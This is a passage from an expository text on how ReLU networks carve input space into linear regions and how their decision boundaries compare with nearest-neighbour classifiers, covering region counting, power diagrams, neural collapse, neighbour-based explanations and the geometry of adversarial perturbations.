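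When only the boundary matters, one can skip the regions that don't contain any of it. Analytical Marching, which Berzins describes, does this for networks that represent three-dimensional objects. It starts from one flat piece of the surface, works out the piece's edges, and crosses each edge to the next piece by switching the responsible unit on or off. The resulting mesh is exact, whereas the grid method in *Occupancy Networks* produces an approximate one.

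None of these methods makes an image classifier's whole boundary accessible. Berzins cites an earlier count of the regions in a network that classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels and had only 22 hidden units. It had on the order of ten million regions, and counting them took tens of hours on a server.

### Why counting is hard

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some count the on/off patterns of the hidden units, while others merge regions that have the same formula. One example network in the paper, with two features and six hidden units, has seven regions by the first method and three by the second.

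Under all six definitions, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for a single hidden layer. It is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and almost nobody expects a fast general method to exist. With one hidden layer, it is easy to tell whether there is more than one region, by checking whether units with the same hinge cancel each other out. With two or more hidden layers, even this question is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor either.

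These are worst-case results about regions. The number of regions is at best a rough guide to the boundary, since many regions contain no part of it and neighbouring regions may have almost the same formula. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped similar formulas in trained networks and replaced each group with a single formula, and the networks kept much of their accuracy.

### Where training puts the hinges

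Before training, the weights are random, and so are the positions of the hinges. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) derived a formula for the expected number of times that units switch along a straight line through such a network's input space. They then trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements per case, and counted the switches along lines between pairs of cases not used in training.

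For networks with two layers of 64 units, the formula predicted about 47 switches between two malignant cases before training, and the measured average was 46.5. Training reduced the number by 24 per cent between malignant cases and by 22 per cent between benign ones, but raised it by 19 per cent between a malignant and a benign case. Each change had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and random start. Along lines between random points unrelated to the data, the number fell by only 4 per cent, so the networks had not become simpler or more complicated everywhere. In networks with three hidden layers, the changes were largest in the last layer.

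On this one data set, training thus moved hinges from within each class to the space between classes. A hinge is only a place where the boundary can bend, so the extra switches are not evidence that the boundary became longer or more crooked.

A network's size is a poor guide to how many of its possible regions it will use. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of equal size to reproduce functions of one variable made of several straight pieces. By the limit for straight lines, a function with four pieces needs at least two hidden units, but the smallest network they trained successfully had 108. For functions with 24 pieces, none of the networks succeeded, although the largest had 192 units and the limit requires only six.

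They also trained a network with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square, each with a random label, and counted the network's regions inside the square. The network had about 1,150 regions before training. After 50,000 passes through the data, it had about 4,200 with 500 examples but only 41 with 10,000. With 10,000 examples it did not form a useful boundary, whereas 1-NN would have fitted the labels immediately. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so this experiment tests how much a small network can memorise. The number of regions may not collapse like this on ordinary data.

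### One weight serves many regions

A network's regions share weights, unlike the cells of 1-NN, so an update for one example can move parts of the boundary far from that example.

The four-point network is small enough to follow an update by hand. Suppose we add a negative example at (0.3, 0.3). There s = 0.6 and the output is 0.1, so the network gets it wrong. One step of gradient descent on this example alone lowers the output there by adjusting each number in proportion to its influence on that output. The second unit is off at this input, so its weights stay the same. If the step is large enough to lower the final constant from −0.5 to −0.55, the new function is

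f(x) = 0.97 ReLU(0.985s − 0.05) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 0.55.

The lower line of the boundary moves from s = 0.5 to about 0.63, so the network now classifies the new example correctly. The upper line also moves, from 1.5 to about 1.34, because the first unit and the final constant also contribute to the output there. It moves farther than the lower line, even though the new example is much closer to the lower line. The point (0.7, 0.7), with s = 1.4, changes from positive to negative. Adding the same example to 1-NN would not change the label of (0.7, 0.7), because its closest example would still be (1, 1).

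All four original examples keep their correct labels after the step. They would keep them with the upper line anywhere between s = 1 and s = 2, so fitting the examples does not determine where the line goes. If training brings the loss close to zero, the network must label its training examples correctly. Away from those examples, the position of the boundary depends on the network's design, the starting weights and the path that training takes.

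Two networks with different weights can have exactly the same boundary. Since ReLU(2t) = 2 ReLU(t), doubling a unit's bias and all the weights going into it, then halving the weights coming out of it, leaves every output of the network unchanged. Comparing the weights of two networks is therefore a poor way to compare their boundaries.

### The size of the boundary

If many boundaries fit the training data, one might guess that the smaller and smoother ones do better on new inputs. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) tested this on three collections of small images in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. Nobody can directly measure a boundary's surface area in a space with thousands of dimensions, but one can estimate the volume of a thin layer around it, which is roughly proportional to the area if the layer is thin enough.

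They sampled 100,000 random points in a chosen part of the input space and counted how many lay within a small distance ε of the boundary. To test each point, they raised or lowered every pixel by ε, in whichever direction increased the loss, and checked whether the network's label changed. This test can miss a nearby piece of boundary, so the estimates are somewhat low. They took measurements around the training images and around boundary points found on straight lines between images of different classes.

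To get networks of varying quality, the researchers varied the rate of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units in each training step to prevent overfitting. They trained ten networks at each rate. Some were convolutional networks, whose units look at small patches of an image and use the same weights for every patch. In these, the boundary around the training images was generally smallest at, or slightly below, the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Between the classes, however, the boundary tended to get larger as dropout increased, so the best convolutional networks did not have a small boundary everywhere.

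Fully connected networks gave less stable results. On handwritten digits, the best accuracy again came with a small boundary around the training images, while the boundary between the classes shrank or grew with dropout depending on the training algorithm. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was highest where the boundary between the classes was largest. On colour photographs, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three low points in the size of the boundary between the classes, but the measurements were noisy. A small boundary is therefore not a reliable sign of a good classifier. Even for the convolutional networks, the experiment does not show that a smaller boundary causes better accuracy, since dropout may affect both.

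### How much the boundary differs between runs

Two training runs on the same data can end with different boundaries because they start from different weights. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* also attributes such differences to the order in which training uses the examples and to the parallel arithmetic of graphics processors. Fixing the starting weights therefore does not always reproduce the same network.

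Somepalli and colleagues compared runs mainly on blends of photographs. For ordinary inputs, *Anti-Distillation* (2020) reports that the gap between two runs' predictions can be as large as the predictions themselves, and gives the example of two medical models that predict different diseases from the same symptoms. The gap can widen if a model's decisions influence its later training data. For example, an advertising system learns from people's reactions to the advertisements it showed, so two copies that begin to differ will then learn from different data. Averaging several networks can make predictions less variable, though methods that improve reproducibility may reduce accuracy somewhat.

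Runs can also differ in how close their boundaries come to the data. One measure of this is certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no change below a given size alters the label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent across ten random seeds, with a gap of 83 per cent between the best and worst. For comparison, it cites a study by Picard of 50 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, in which accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent and a gap of 0.5 per cent between the best and worst. Some of the variation in robustness may come from the proofs, since a program can fail to certify an input that is far from the boundary.

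The differences in certified robustness between seeds do not seem to be only luck with the test inputs. An earlier study found almost no correlation (3.1 per cent) between a seed's accuracy on one test set and its accuracy on another. For certified robustness, the correlation was 96.3 per cent on one data set and 45.5 per cent on another. On the first data set, a seed that gave a robust network on some test inputs almost always did so on others.

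## When a network acts as a nearest-neighbour rule

A trained ReLU network and 1-NN both cut the input space into convex regions with flat sides. In some settings, a network also provably gives the same answers as a rule that finds the closest centre or takes a vote among stored examples. These settings differ in what takes the place of the stored examples and in how the rule measures distance.

### Regions with a centre and a radius

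A power diagram is a Voronoi diagram in which each centre also has a radius. An input x belongs to the region whose centre μ and radius r give the smallest value of

‖x − μ‖² − r.

Strictly, r is the square of the radius one would draw around μ, but the literature calls r itself the radius. If all the radii are equal, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Increasing a centre's radius extends its region into those of its neighbours. The walls stay flat, because x·x cancels as it does for 1-NN, but a wall no longer has to lie halfway between two centres, or even between them. On a line with centres at 0 and 2 and equal radii, the wall is at 1. If the centre at 0 has r = 8 and the other has r = 0, the wall moves to 3, so the centre at 2 lies in the region of the centre at 0.

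Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that every ReLU layer divides its inputs in this way. Suppose the layer's units have weights wₖ and biases bₖ. The region where a particular set of units is on has

μ = the sum of wₖ over those units,

r = ‖μ‖² + 2 × the sum of bₖ over those units.

If we put these into the first formula, ‖μ‖² cancels, leaving x·x minus twice the sum of wₖ·x + bₖ over the chosen units. Since x·x is the same for every region, the set of units with the largest sum gives the smallest value. The sum is largest when it includes every unit for which wₖ·x + bₖ is positive and no others. The units with positive values are exactly the ones that are on at x.

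The network for the four points has hinges at s = 0 and s = 1, where s = x₁ + x₂, and gives the following diagram.

| Units on | Centre | r | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | s ≤ 0 |
| first only | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 < s ≤ 1 |
| both | (2, 2) | 6 | s > 1 |
| second only | (1, 1) | 0 | empty |

The last pattern never occurs because it has the same centre as "first only" and a smaller radius. That centre, (1, 1), lies at s = 2, outside its own region. It comes from the weights and only happens to coincide with a training example. That example is negative, while the region around s = 1 contains both positive examples. A centre has no label, and the nearest one determines only which linear formula applies. Unlike in 1-NN, the boundary can run through the middle of a region, as it does here at s = 0.5.

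With more layers, the diagrams are nested. The second layer's power diagram lies in the space of the first layer's outputs and subdivides each first-layer region separately. Balestriero and colleagues' formula still gives a centre as the gradient, with respect to the input, of the sum of the layer's outputs. One backward pass computes it for any input. But Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, point out that comparing distances to these centres no longer reproduces the regions of the whole network. In a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Balestriero and colleagues found that the centres moved away from their regions as depth increased.

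They also checked whether any images shared a region in networks of standard size, and never found two that did, before, during or after training. A 1-NN cell also contains one training example (unless there are duplicates), but most of a large network's regions contain none. The network's advantage is speed. A layer with 64 units has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, yet 64 weighted sums are enough to find the right one. This works because every centre is a sum of some of the same 64 weight vectors, which also prevents the centres from moving independently to match the examples.

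Under some conditions, a region's centre lines up with a training example. Walker and colleagues consider sparse data sets, meaning that a network can change its loss on one example without affecting its loss on the others. They limit the size of the network's local formula at each training example and look for the classifier with the lowest loss. In that classifier, the local formula's weights at an example xᵢ are all multiples of xᵢ, and so is the region's centre. Near xᵢ the network then scores an input x by the product xᵢ·x, as if it were comparing x with a stored copy of xᵢ. In trained networks, the alignment is partial. On a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits, adding altered copies of the images to the training set reduced it, and on CIFAR-10 it rose with the size of the network.

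### Infinitely wide and deep networks

A different result concerns the network's answers directly. It needs the idea of a kernel, a function K(x, a) that measures how similar two inputs are. A simple way to classify with a kernel is to let every stored example vote, weighted by its similarity to the query. If the labels yᵢ are +1 and −1, the answer is the sign of

y₁K(x, a₁) + … + yₙK(x, aₙ).

A kernel machine also uses the similarities among the stored examples, and it sets the weights of the votes so that it reproduces the training labels.

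Every network has a neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the output at another. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights at those inputs. Similarity in this sense can be very different from closeness. In the four-point network, the kernel is 2.54 for (0.3, 0.3) with itself and 3.26 for (0.3, 0.3) with (0.7, 0.7), which is why the earlier training step on (0.3, 0.3) changed the output at (0.7, 0.7) more than the output at (0.3, 0.3) itself.

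The kernel usually changes during training because the weights change. In very wide networks with suitable random starting weights, it hardly changes, and in the limit of infinite width, gradient descent gives the same classifier as a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) takes this limit and then lets the number of layers grow without bound. It proves that the resulting classifier depends on the average value and average slope of the activation function, the fixed function (such as ReLU) that each unit applies to its weighted sum. Both averages are taken over inputs that follow a standard normal distribution.

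| Average value | Average slope | Classifier in the limit | Example of an activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 1-NN | (t² − 1)/√2 |
| zero | not zero | distance-weighted vote | (t³ + (√6 − 3)t)/√12 |
| not zero | any | majority vote of the whole training set | max{0, t} (ReLU) |

This happens because each layer with the activation function (t² − 1)/√2 squares the similarity between two inputs' activations. Suppose the closest stored example has similarity 0.9 to the query and another has 0.8. After five layers the values are about 0.034 and 0.0008, so the closest example has about 43 times the weight of the other. After ten layers the ratio is about 10⁵², and the other example's weight is negligible.

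When the average slope is not zero, small similarities shrink by a constant factor per layer, so distant examples keep some weight relative to close ones. The vote of an example at distance D is then roughly proportional to 1/D^α, where the activation function determines α. For the earlier query (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances are 0.13 and 1.13 to the positive points and 0.53 and 0.73 to the negative points. With α = 2, the positive votes total about 8.6 and the negative votes 3.3, so the answer is "positive", whereas 3-NN gave "negative".

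If α equals the number of dimensions of the data, the error of this weighted vote approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier as the training set grows. The cubic function in the table achieves this for two-dimensional data. A larger α makes the vote behave more like a nearest-neighbour rule, and a smaller α makes it behave more like a majority vote.

With ReLU, the similarities between all pairs of different inputs approach the same value, so every stored example has an equal vote. The infinitely deep ReLU network therefore gives every query the more common label in the training set. It has no decision boundary, like *k*-NN with *k* = *n*. (For activation functions with a non-zero average, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this in all but one special class. ReLU belongs to that class, and there they checked the functions that earlier work had analysed.)

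Real ReLU networks do better than this. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so always giving the same answer would be right 10 per cent of the time, but the ResNet-18 networks of Somepalli and colleagues reached 95.3 per cent. The theorem covers fully connected networks without biases, on data that lie on part of a sphere. Researchers do not yet know whether finite networks can be optimal in the same way. Even for infinite networks, the error may fall very slowly as the number of examples grows. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a logarithmic rate for distance-weighted votes of this kind, so many times more examples would bring only a small improvement.

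The most important thing the infinite limit leaves out is feature learning. In that limit, the kernel is fixed before the network sees any data, so training cannot change which inputs count as similar, whereas in ordinary networks it can. Walker and colleagues use this difference to separate two regimes of training, a linear one with a fixed kernel and a feature-learning one in which the kernel changes. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new inputs only much later. A common explanation, which they cite, is that the network starts in the linear regime and takes a long time to leave it.

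A kernel machine can acquire some of this ability. A recursive feature machine, which Walker and colleagues also study, starts with a kernel that decreases with ordinary distance and fits the votes. It then uses the classifier's gradients at the training examples to set the table of numbers M in a metric-learning distance, which then gives more weight to the directions that most affect the output. It repeats these two steps several times. On a large collection of tabular data sets, such machines reached an average test accuracy of 84.9 per cent. They classify by similarity to stored examples and also learn how to measure that similarity, but they use the same M for all inputs.

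### Neural collapse

The last layer of an ordinary finite network can come close to a nearest-centre rule with one centre per class. The last layer receives a list of numbers h, the activations of the layer before it, and gives class *c* the score w_c·h + b_c. The class with the highest score wins. By the same algebra as for the regions of a ReLU layer, this is the class for which

‖h − w_c‖² − r_c is smallest, with r_c = ‖w_c‖² + 2b_c.

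So any network with a linear last layer picks the nearest of several centres, after adjusting the distances for each centre's radius. These centres generally have no obvious relation to the data.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the relation becomes simple if training goes on long enough. They trained three standard network designs on seven data sets and continued after the training error had reached zero. The loss can still fall then, because the network can become more confident in answers that are already correct. As it fell, the activations h of all training examples in a class moved closer to their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached an arrangement in which they have equal lengths and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible.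 With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with ten the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. The weights w_c also lined up with the class means. As a result, the network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to h. Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the other changes. If the centres all have the same length and the biases do not favour any class, the radii are equal and cancel. Each w_c is then a scaled copy of its class mean, so the nearest centre and the nearest class mean belong to the same class.

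The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes how researchers measure the last of these changes. They compute the share of examples, often from the training set, that the nearest-mean rule misclassifies. This test is weak on the training set, because if every training example sits at its class mean and the network classifies them all correctly, the nearest-mean rule must do so too. For a new input, h may lie far from all the means, and whether the network and the rule agree depends on how close to equal the lengths and angles have become.

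According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a classifier can collapse completely only if training continues past zero error and the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions of h. With more classes, the means cannot all be equally far apart. A language model that chooses the next word from tens of thousands of candidates, with only a few thousand dimensions, has too many classes. Where the conditions hold, the pattern is regular enough to be useful. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the last layer's weights as a stand-in for the class means and tracks how evenly spread they are.

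Neural collapse describes only the network's final step. In the space of h, the boundary between two classes is a flat surface halfway between their means, but in the space of inputs the earlier layers can bend it. Two training runs can both collapse and still disagree on a new input, because collapse determines where the training examples end up but not where other inputs do. Unlike *k*-NN, the rule keeps one average per class and no individual examples.

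### *k*-NN written as a network

Conversely, *k*-NN can be turned into a network. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, showed how to do this exactly for two classes and any odd *k*. The network has three layers, and its weights come straight from the stored examples, so it needs no training.

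The first layer has one unit for each pair of a positive example uᵢ and a negative example uⱼ. The unit computes

zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ)·(x − mᵢⱼ),

where mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between the two examples. This is zero on their bisector and positive on the side of uᵢ. Multiplied out, it equals the squared distance from x to uⱼ minus the squared distance from x to uᵢ.

The other two layers select values by rank. Let *q* = (*k* + 1)/2, the number of votes that makes a majority. For each negative example, the second layer takes the *q*-th largest of its *zᵢⱼ*. The third layer takes the *q*-th smallest of those results. The final output *g* is therefore the squared distance to the *q*-th closest negative example minus the squared distance to the *q*-th closest positive one. It is positive exactly when the *q*-th closest positive example is nearer than the *q*-th closest negative one, which is when *k*-NN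 classifies the input as positive.

For the query (0.8, 0.3) and *k* = 1, g is 0.53 − 0.13 = 0.40, so the answer is "positive". For *k* = 3, g uses the second-closest point of each class and is 0.73 − 1.13 = −0.40, so the answer is "negative". Both answers match the votes counted earlier.

For *k* = 1, the two upper layers take an ordinary maximum and minimum, which ReLU units can compute because max{a, b} = b + max{0, a − b}. A ReLU network can therefore have exactly the same boundary as 1-NN on any finite training set. Training might not find such a network, which would also be very large. With 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, the first layer alone would have 25 million units.

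Bley and colleagues use the network to explain which features were responsible for an answer. The vote in *k*-NN is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero there and methods that rely on gradients cannot explain it. But the network's output g changes smoothly within each of its pieces. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes g back through the layers, dividing it among the units and finally among the features. Because the sums over pairs of examples split into separate sums, an explanation takes about as much computation as running *k*-NN twice.

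For our query with *k* = 1, the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) determines the output. These examples differ only in x₂, so x₁ gets no credit. The credit for x₂ depends on the reference point. Measured from the midpoint (1, 0.5), x₂ contributes +0.4, because 0.3 is on the positive side of 0.5. Measured from the origin, it contributes −0.6, because raising x₂ from 0 to 0.3 brings the query closer to the negative example. Both values are correct for their reference points. Bley and colleagues' method has a setting that moves the reference point between these two, and intermediate positions gave the most accurate explanations.

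They measured an explanation's accuracy by removing features in the order it ranked them and recording how soon the classifier's answer changed. By this measure, their method did better than common general-purpose ones across a wide range of data sets. The test checks whether an explanation finds the features that affect the classifier's answer, not whether those features are related to the true class.

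### Neighbours in a learned feature space

For the four points, the example network labels a quarter of the unit square differently from 1-NN. The two classifiers agree everywhere if 1-NN compares the outputs of the hidden units instead of the inputs. The hidden units map the negative examples to (0, 0) and (2, 1), and both positive examples to (1, 0). The point (0.4, 0.4), which 1-NN labelled negative, maps to (0.8, 0). Its closest examples are now the two positive ones, so 1-NN labels it positive. In the input plane, the new 1-NN boundary consists of the lines s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, which are also the network's boundary.

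In larger networks the match is looser, but learned features still make *k*-NN much more accurate. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, using a small convolutional network and a hybrid called NN-kNN on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier got right.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
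|---|---|---|
| *k*-NN on pixels | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| *k*-NN on the trained network's features | 64.7 | 86.9 |
| NN-kNN on the same features | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| NN-kNN trained together with its features | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| The network itself | 68.9 | 87.5 |

Almost all of the improvement over pixels comes from the network's features. A plain vote among nearest neighbours, using those features, does nearly as well as the network's last layers.

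NN-kNN keeps stored examples inside the network and computes a weighted distance from the query to each of a sample of them, 500 in these runs. Each stored example has its own range. It becomes active when the query lies well within that range, and its activation is close to zero when the query lies outside. Each active example then adds to the score of its class. All of these steps are smooth, so gradient descent can train the feature weights, the ranges and the strength of each example's vote together with the layers that compute the features. The results suggest that training them together matters, since NN-kNN did worse than plain *k*-NN on features trained for another classifier.

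NN-kNN can also give different examples different feature weights. This helped on an artificial data set in which only one of two features matters, and which one depends on where the input lies. NN-kNN reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on it, against 67.3 per cent for an ordinary network. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, it was slightly less accurate than the network it replaced, at 36.8 against 37.6 per cent. All of these figures are probably slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues used the test accuracy to decide when to stop training. The image networks were also weak by current standards, so it is unclear whether the hybrid would be as accurate as a strong network.

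A simpler approach leaves the trained network as it is and adds the neighbours afterwards. Schneider and Casanova (2025), in *Improving classifier decision boundaries and interpretability using nearest neighbors*, argue that boundaries usually run through regions with few training examples, where a handful of them can have too much effect. Their method finds the query's *k* nearest training examples in the feature space of some layer, and computes

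w × (the network's output for the query) + (1 − w) × (its average output for the neighbours).

*Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* (Schneider, 2023), an earlier version of the work, uses *k* = 3 and w = 0.88 as its standard setting. With two classes and probability outputs, the neighbours can then overturn a "positive" only if the network gave it a probability below 0.57, so the method changes answers only for inputs close to the boundary. On three networks trained on ImageNet, about 99 per cent of the answers stayed the same, and the inputs whose answers changed were on average farther from their neighbours than other inputs.

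The gains were small, and Schneider and Casanova describe the benefits as "minor but favorable". On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.5 per cent for the VGG-13 network and from 85.2 to 85.4 per cent for a small ResNet. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where VGG-13 went from 50.5 to 53.6 per cent with a weight of w = 0.76. On ImageNet the gains were between 0.05 and 0.10 percentage points, which for one of the networks meant 27 more correct answers on 50,000 images.

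The choice of layer also mattered. For the small ResNet on CIFAR-10, neighbours from the layer just before the output brought no measurable gain, while neighbours from an earlier layer brought one percentage point. Schneider explains that the final layers make all the examples of a class look alike, so distances there carry little information beyond the class. In the extreme case, neural collapse, every training example of a class has the same features, so they are all equally close to the query and the choice of which ones to show is arbitrary.

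### From "these are the neighbours" to "this is why"

Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "frog" could look up the closest training examples in its feature space and find three frogs. In an ordinary network, those three play no part in computing the label, since the network would give the same answer if someone deleted the whole training set. In *k*-NN, the neighbours' votes produce the answer. The same is true of the final step in NN-kNN, and Ye and colleagues stress the contrast with methods that look up similar examples after the prediction.

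The neighbours might still be a good summary of what the network does, as they are for the four points. To check this, one can count how often *k*-NN in the feature space gives the same answer as the network. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the two methods' accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by 4.2 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 4.2 per cent of the test images, and probably on more. When they disagree, the neighbours support an answer that the network did not give.

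Agreement alone doesn't show that the neighbours explain the network's answer, because the neighbours can change when the network's behaviour does not. Suppose two hidden units give the query the values (1, 1), example A the values (1, 2) and example B the values (2.5, 1). A is closer. Doubling the second unit's values and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the query and the examples move to (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2.5, 2), and B is now closer. If A and B have different labels, the nearest-neighbour explanation now supports a different class. Multiplying each unit's value by its outgoing weights before measuring distance would remove this problem, but the network's answers still would not determine which layer or distance measure to use.

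In the averaging method, the neighbours have a limited effect on the answer. With w = 0.88 and three neighbours, the network's output for the query supplies 88 per cent of the final score and each neighbour supplies 4 per cent. Each neighbour contributes the network's output for that neighbour, so even this part of the score doesn't come directly from the labels. Schneider distinguishes this contribution from influence, which is how much the prediction would change if the network were retrained without an example. An example can have a large influence without being a close neighbour, because training on it changes weights that many regions share.

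Even when the neighbours do produce the answer, they don't show which of their properties matter. In the hidden space of the four-point network, the closest examples to (0.4, 0.4) are (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the features of all three points have similar sums. A person who saw only the examples could just as easily guess that a point is positive when its two features differ. The other family of networks learned that rule, which would make (0.4, 0.4) negative. Schneider leaves it to a person to work out what the neighbours have in common, with the help of other methods if necessary.

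The activated examples in NN-kNN can be puzzling in the same way. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active example was, understandably, "I loved this film", but the next was a joke about not rushing to the theatre, labelled negative. Ye and colleagues also describe images that the model classified correctly even though the most active examples belonged to another class. They have not yet formally tested whether such explanations help people.

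*PCNN* retrieves neighbours from several of the classes that a network ranks as most probable, and a separate model compares each neighbour with the query. Adjusting the network's scores with these comparisons made the network more accurate on photographs of birds, cars and dogs. If people see neighbours only from the network's top class, every picture appears to support its answer. In a study, people were less likely to rely too heavily on the AI, and made more accurate decisions, when they saw neighbours from several probable classes instead of the top class alone.

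## Inputs that lie off the data

A nearest-neighbour rule and a trained network can agree on every real example and still give different answers elsewhere. Inputs off the data may be close to it, such as a photograph with a little carefully chosen noise added, or far from it, such as an image of pure static. 1-NN gives any such input the label of the nearest stored example, while a ReLU network applies the linear formula for the region containing the input.

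### Directions in which the data do not vary

Handwritten digits differ in slant, width, stroke thickness and a modest number of other properties. Images of them therefore lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the 784-dimensional pixel space. This surface is called the data manifold, and its codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus its own. A curve has codimension 1 in the plane and codimension 500 in a 501-dimensional space.

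Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, chosen to move it across the decision boundary. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that a key reason they work is high codimension, meaning that the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training pushes the boundary to separate the classes on the manifold, but hardly constrains how close the boundary comes to the data in directions that lead off the manifold.

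The four-point network can illustrate this. Suppose every input has 10,000 additional features, which are zero in all four examples. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so the weights on the extra features keep their random starting values. Say each of them is 0.1 or −0.1, and the same for both hidden units. To carry the example (0, 0) across the boundary, an attacker must raise the weighted sum s from 0 to 0.5. With x₁ and x₂ alone, this takes a move of length 0.35. With all the features it takes a move of length 0.05, and no extra feature changes by more than 0.0005. (Programs usually pick smaller starting weights when there are more features, which weakens the effect.)

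1-NN does not have this problem. All the stored examples have zeros in the extra features, so changing those features adds the same amount to every squared distance and does not change which example is nearest. The boundary stays 0.5 away from (0, 0), however many features there are.

The same holds for any flat sheet of examples. The bisector of two examples is perpendicular to the line between them, so the walls between Voronoi cells extend from the sheet in every direction perpendicular to it. If the manifold is curved, the cells still stretch along these directions as long as the examples are dense.

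### How many examples it takes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turned this observation into a theorem about sampling. Picture an ideal boundary, every point of which is equally far from the manifolds of two classes, and let ρ be the shortest distance from it to the data. An attacker may move an input by up to ε, which is less than ρ. Every point of the manifold has a stored example of its own class within a distance δ. Then 1-NN classifies every perturbed input correctly if

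δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε).

In the proof, a perturbed input is at most ε + δ away from some example of its own class. The manifolds of different classes are at least 2ρ apart, so the input is at least 2ρ − ε away from every example of another class. The condition ensures that ε + δ is no larger than 2ρ − ε.

The theorem compares 1-NN with a learner that gives the right answer within a distance ρ of each training example, but may answer anything elsewhere. This learner is a simplified model of adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly looks for the worst perturbation of each training example and trains the network on it. The learner needs δ ≤ ρ − ε, so its examples have to be twice as dense in each direction as those for 1-NN.

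For flat manifolds, one can calculate the exact requirements on δ. Suppose the two classes lie on parallel sheets that are 2 apart, so that ρ = 1, and ε is 0.5. The hardest input for 1-NN is 0.5 from its own sheet and 1.5 from the other. By Pythagoras, its distance to the nearest example on its own sheet is at most √(0.5² + δ²), which is within 1.5 as long as δ ≤ 1.41. The other learner needs this distance to be within 1, so δ can be at most 0.87.

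The ratio of 1.41 to 0.87 is only 1.63, but it compounds with each dimension of the sheet. The second learner needs about 2.7 times as many examples as 1-NN in two dimensions, 135 times as many in ten, and 18,000 times as many in twenty.

A radius of ρ is also a generous assumption, because adversarial training normally uses balls only as large as the perturbations it is meant to resist. If examples lie on a grid in a two-dimensional sheet, and the balls around them are just large enough to cover the sheet, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula implies that the balls fill at most a fraction π/*m* of the layer of the same thickness around the sheet, where *m* is the number of features. That limit is 31 per cent with ten features and 0.6 per cent with 500. Adversarial training does not search the rest of the layer for perturbations.

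These results compare guarantees. A real network's outputs outside the balls are not arbitrary, because its formulas carry over from one point to the next. It may therefore need far fewer examples than the model implies.

### A robust boundary needs more pieces

Besides density, a ReLU network may need many linear regions, because its boundary has at most one flat piece per region and may need many pieces to stay away from both classes.

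Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two concentric circles as an example, one for each class. Let their radii be 1 and 3. A boundary between them is a closed chain of line segments. The longest segment that fits touches the inner circle in the middle and ends on the outer circle, and it covers an angle of 2 arccos(1/3), or about 141 degrees. At least three segments are therefore needed to go all the way round. If the network must also withstand perturbations of size ε, the boundary has to stay between circles of radius 1 + ε and 3 − ε, and the minimum becomes

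π / arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)), rounded up.

| ε | Minimum number of segments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 23 |

No chain of segments can reach ε = 1, because that requires a perfect circle of radius 2. The number of linear regions needed grows very quickly with the number of features. For two concentric spheres in a space with ten features, the paper's lower bound for ε = 0.99 is more than 300 million regions. A network can therefore be large enough to classify the data perfectly but too small to do so robustly.

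Making 1-NN more robust takes more examples. On the two circles with ε = 0.99, the sampling theorem requires an example within 0.02 of every point, which takes about 630 evenly spaced examples.

### Circles, planes and digits

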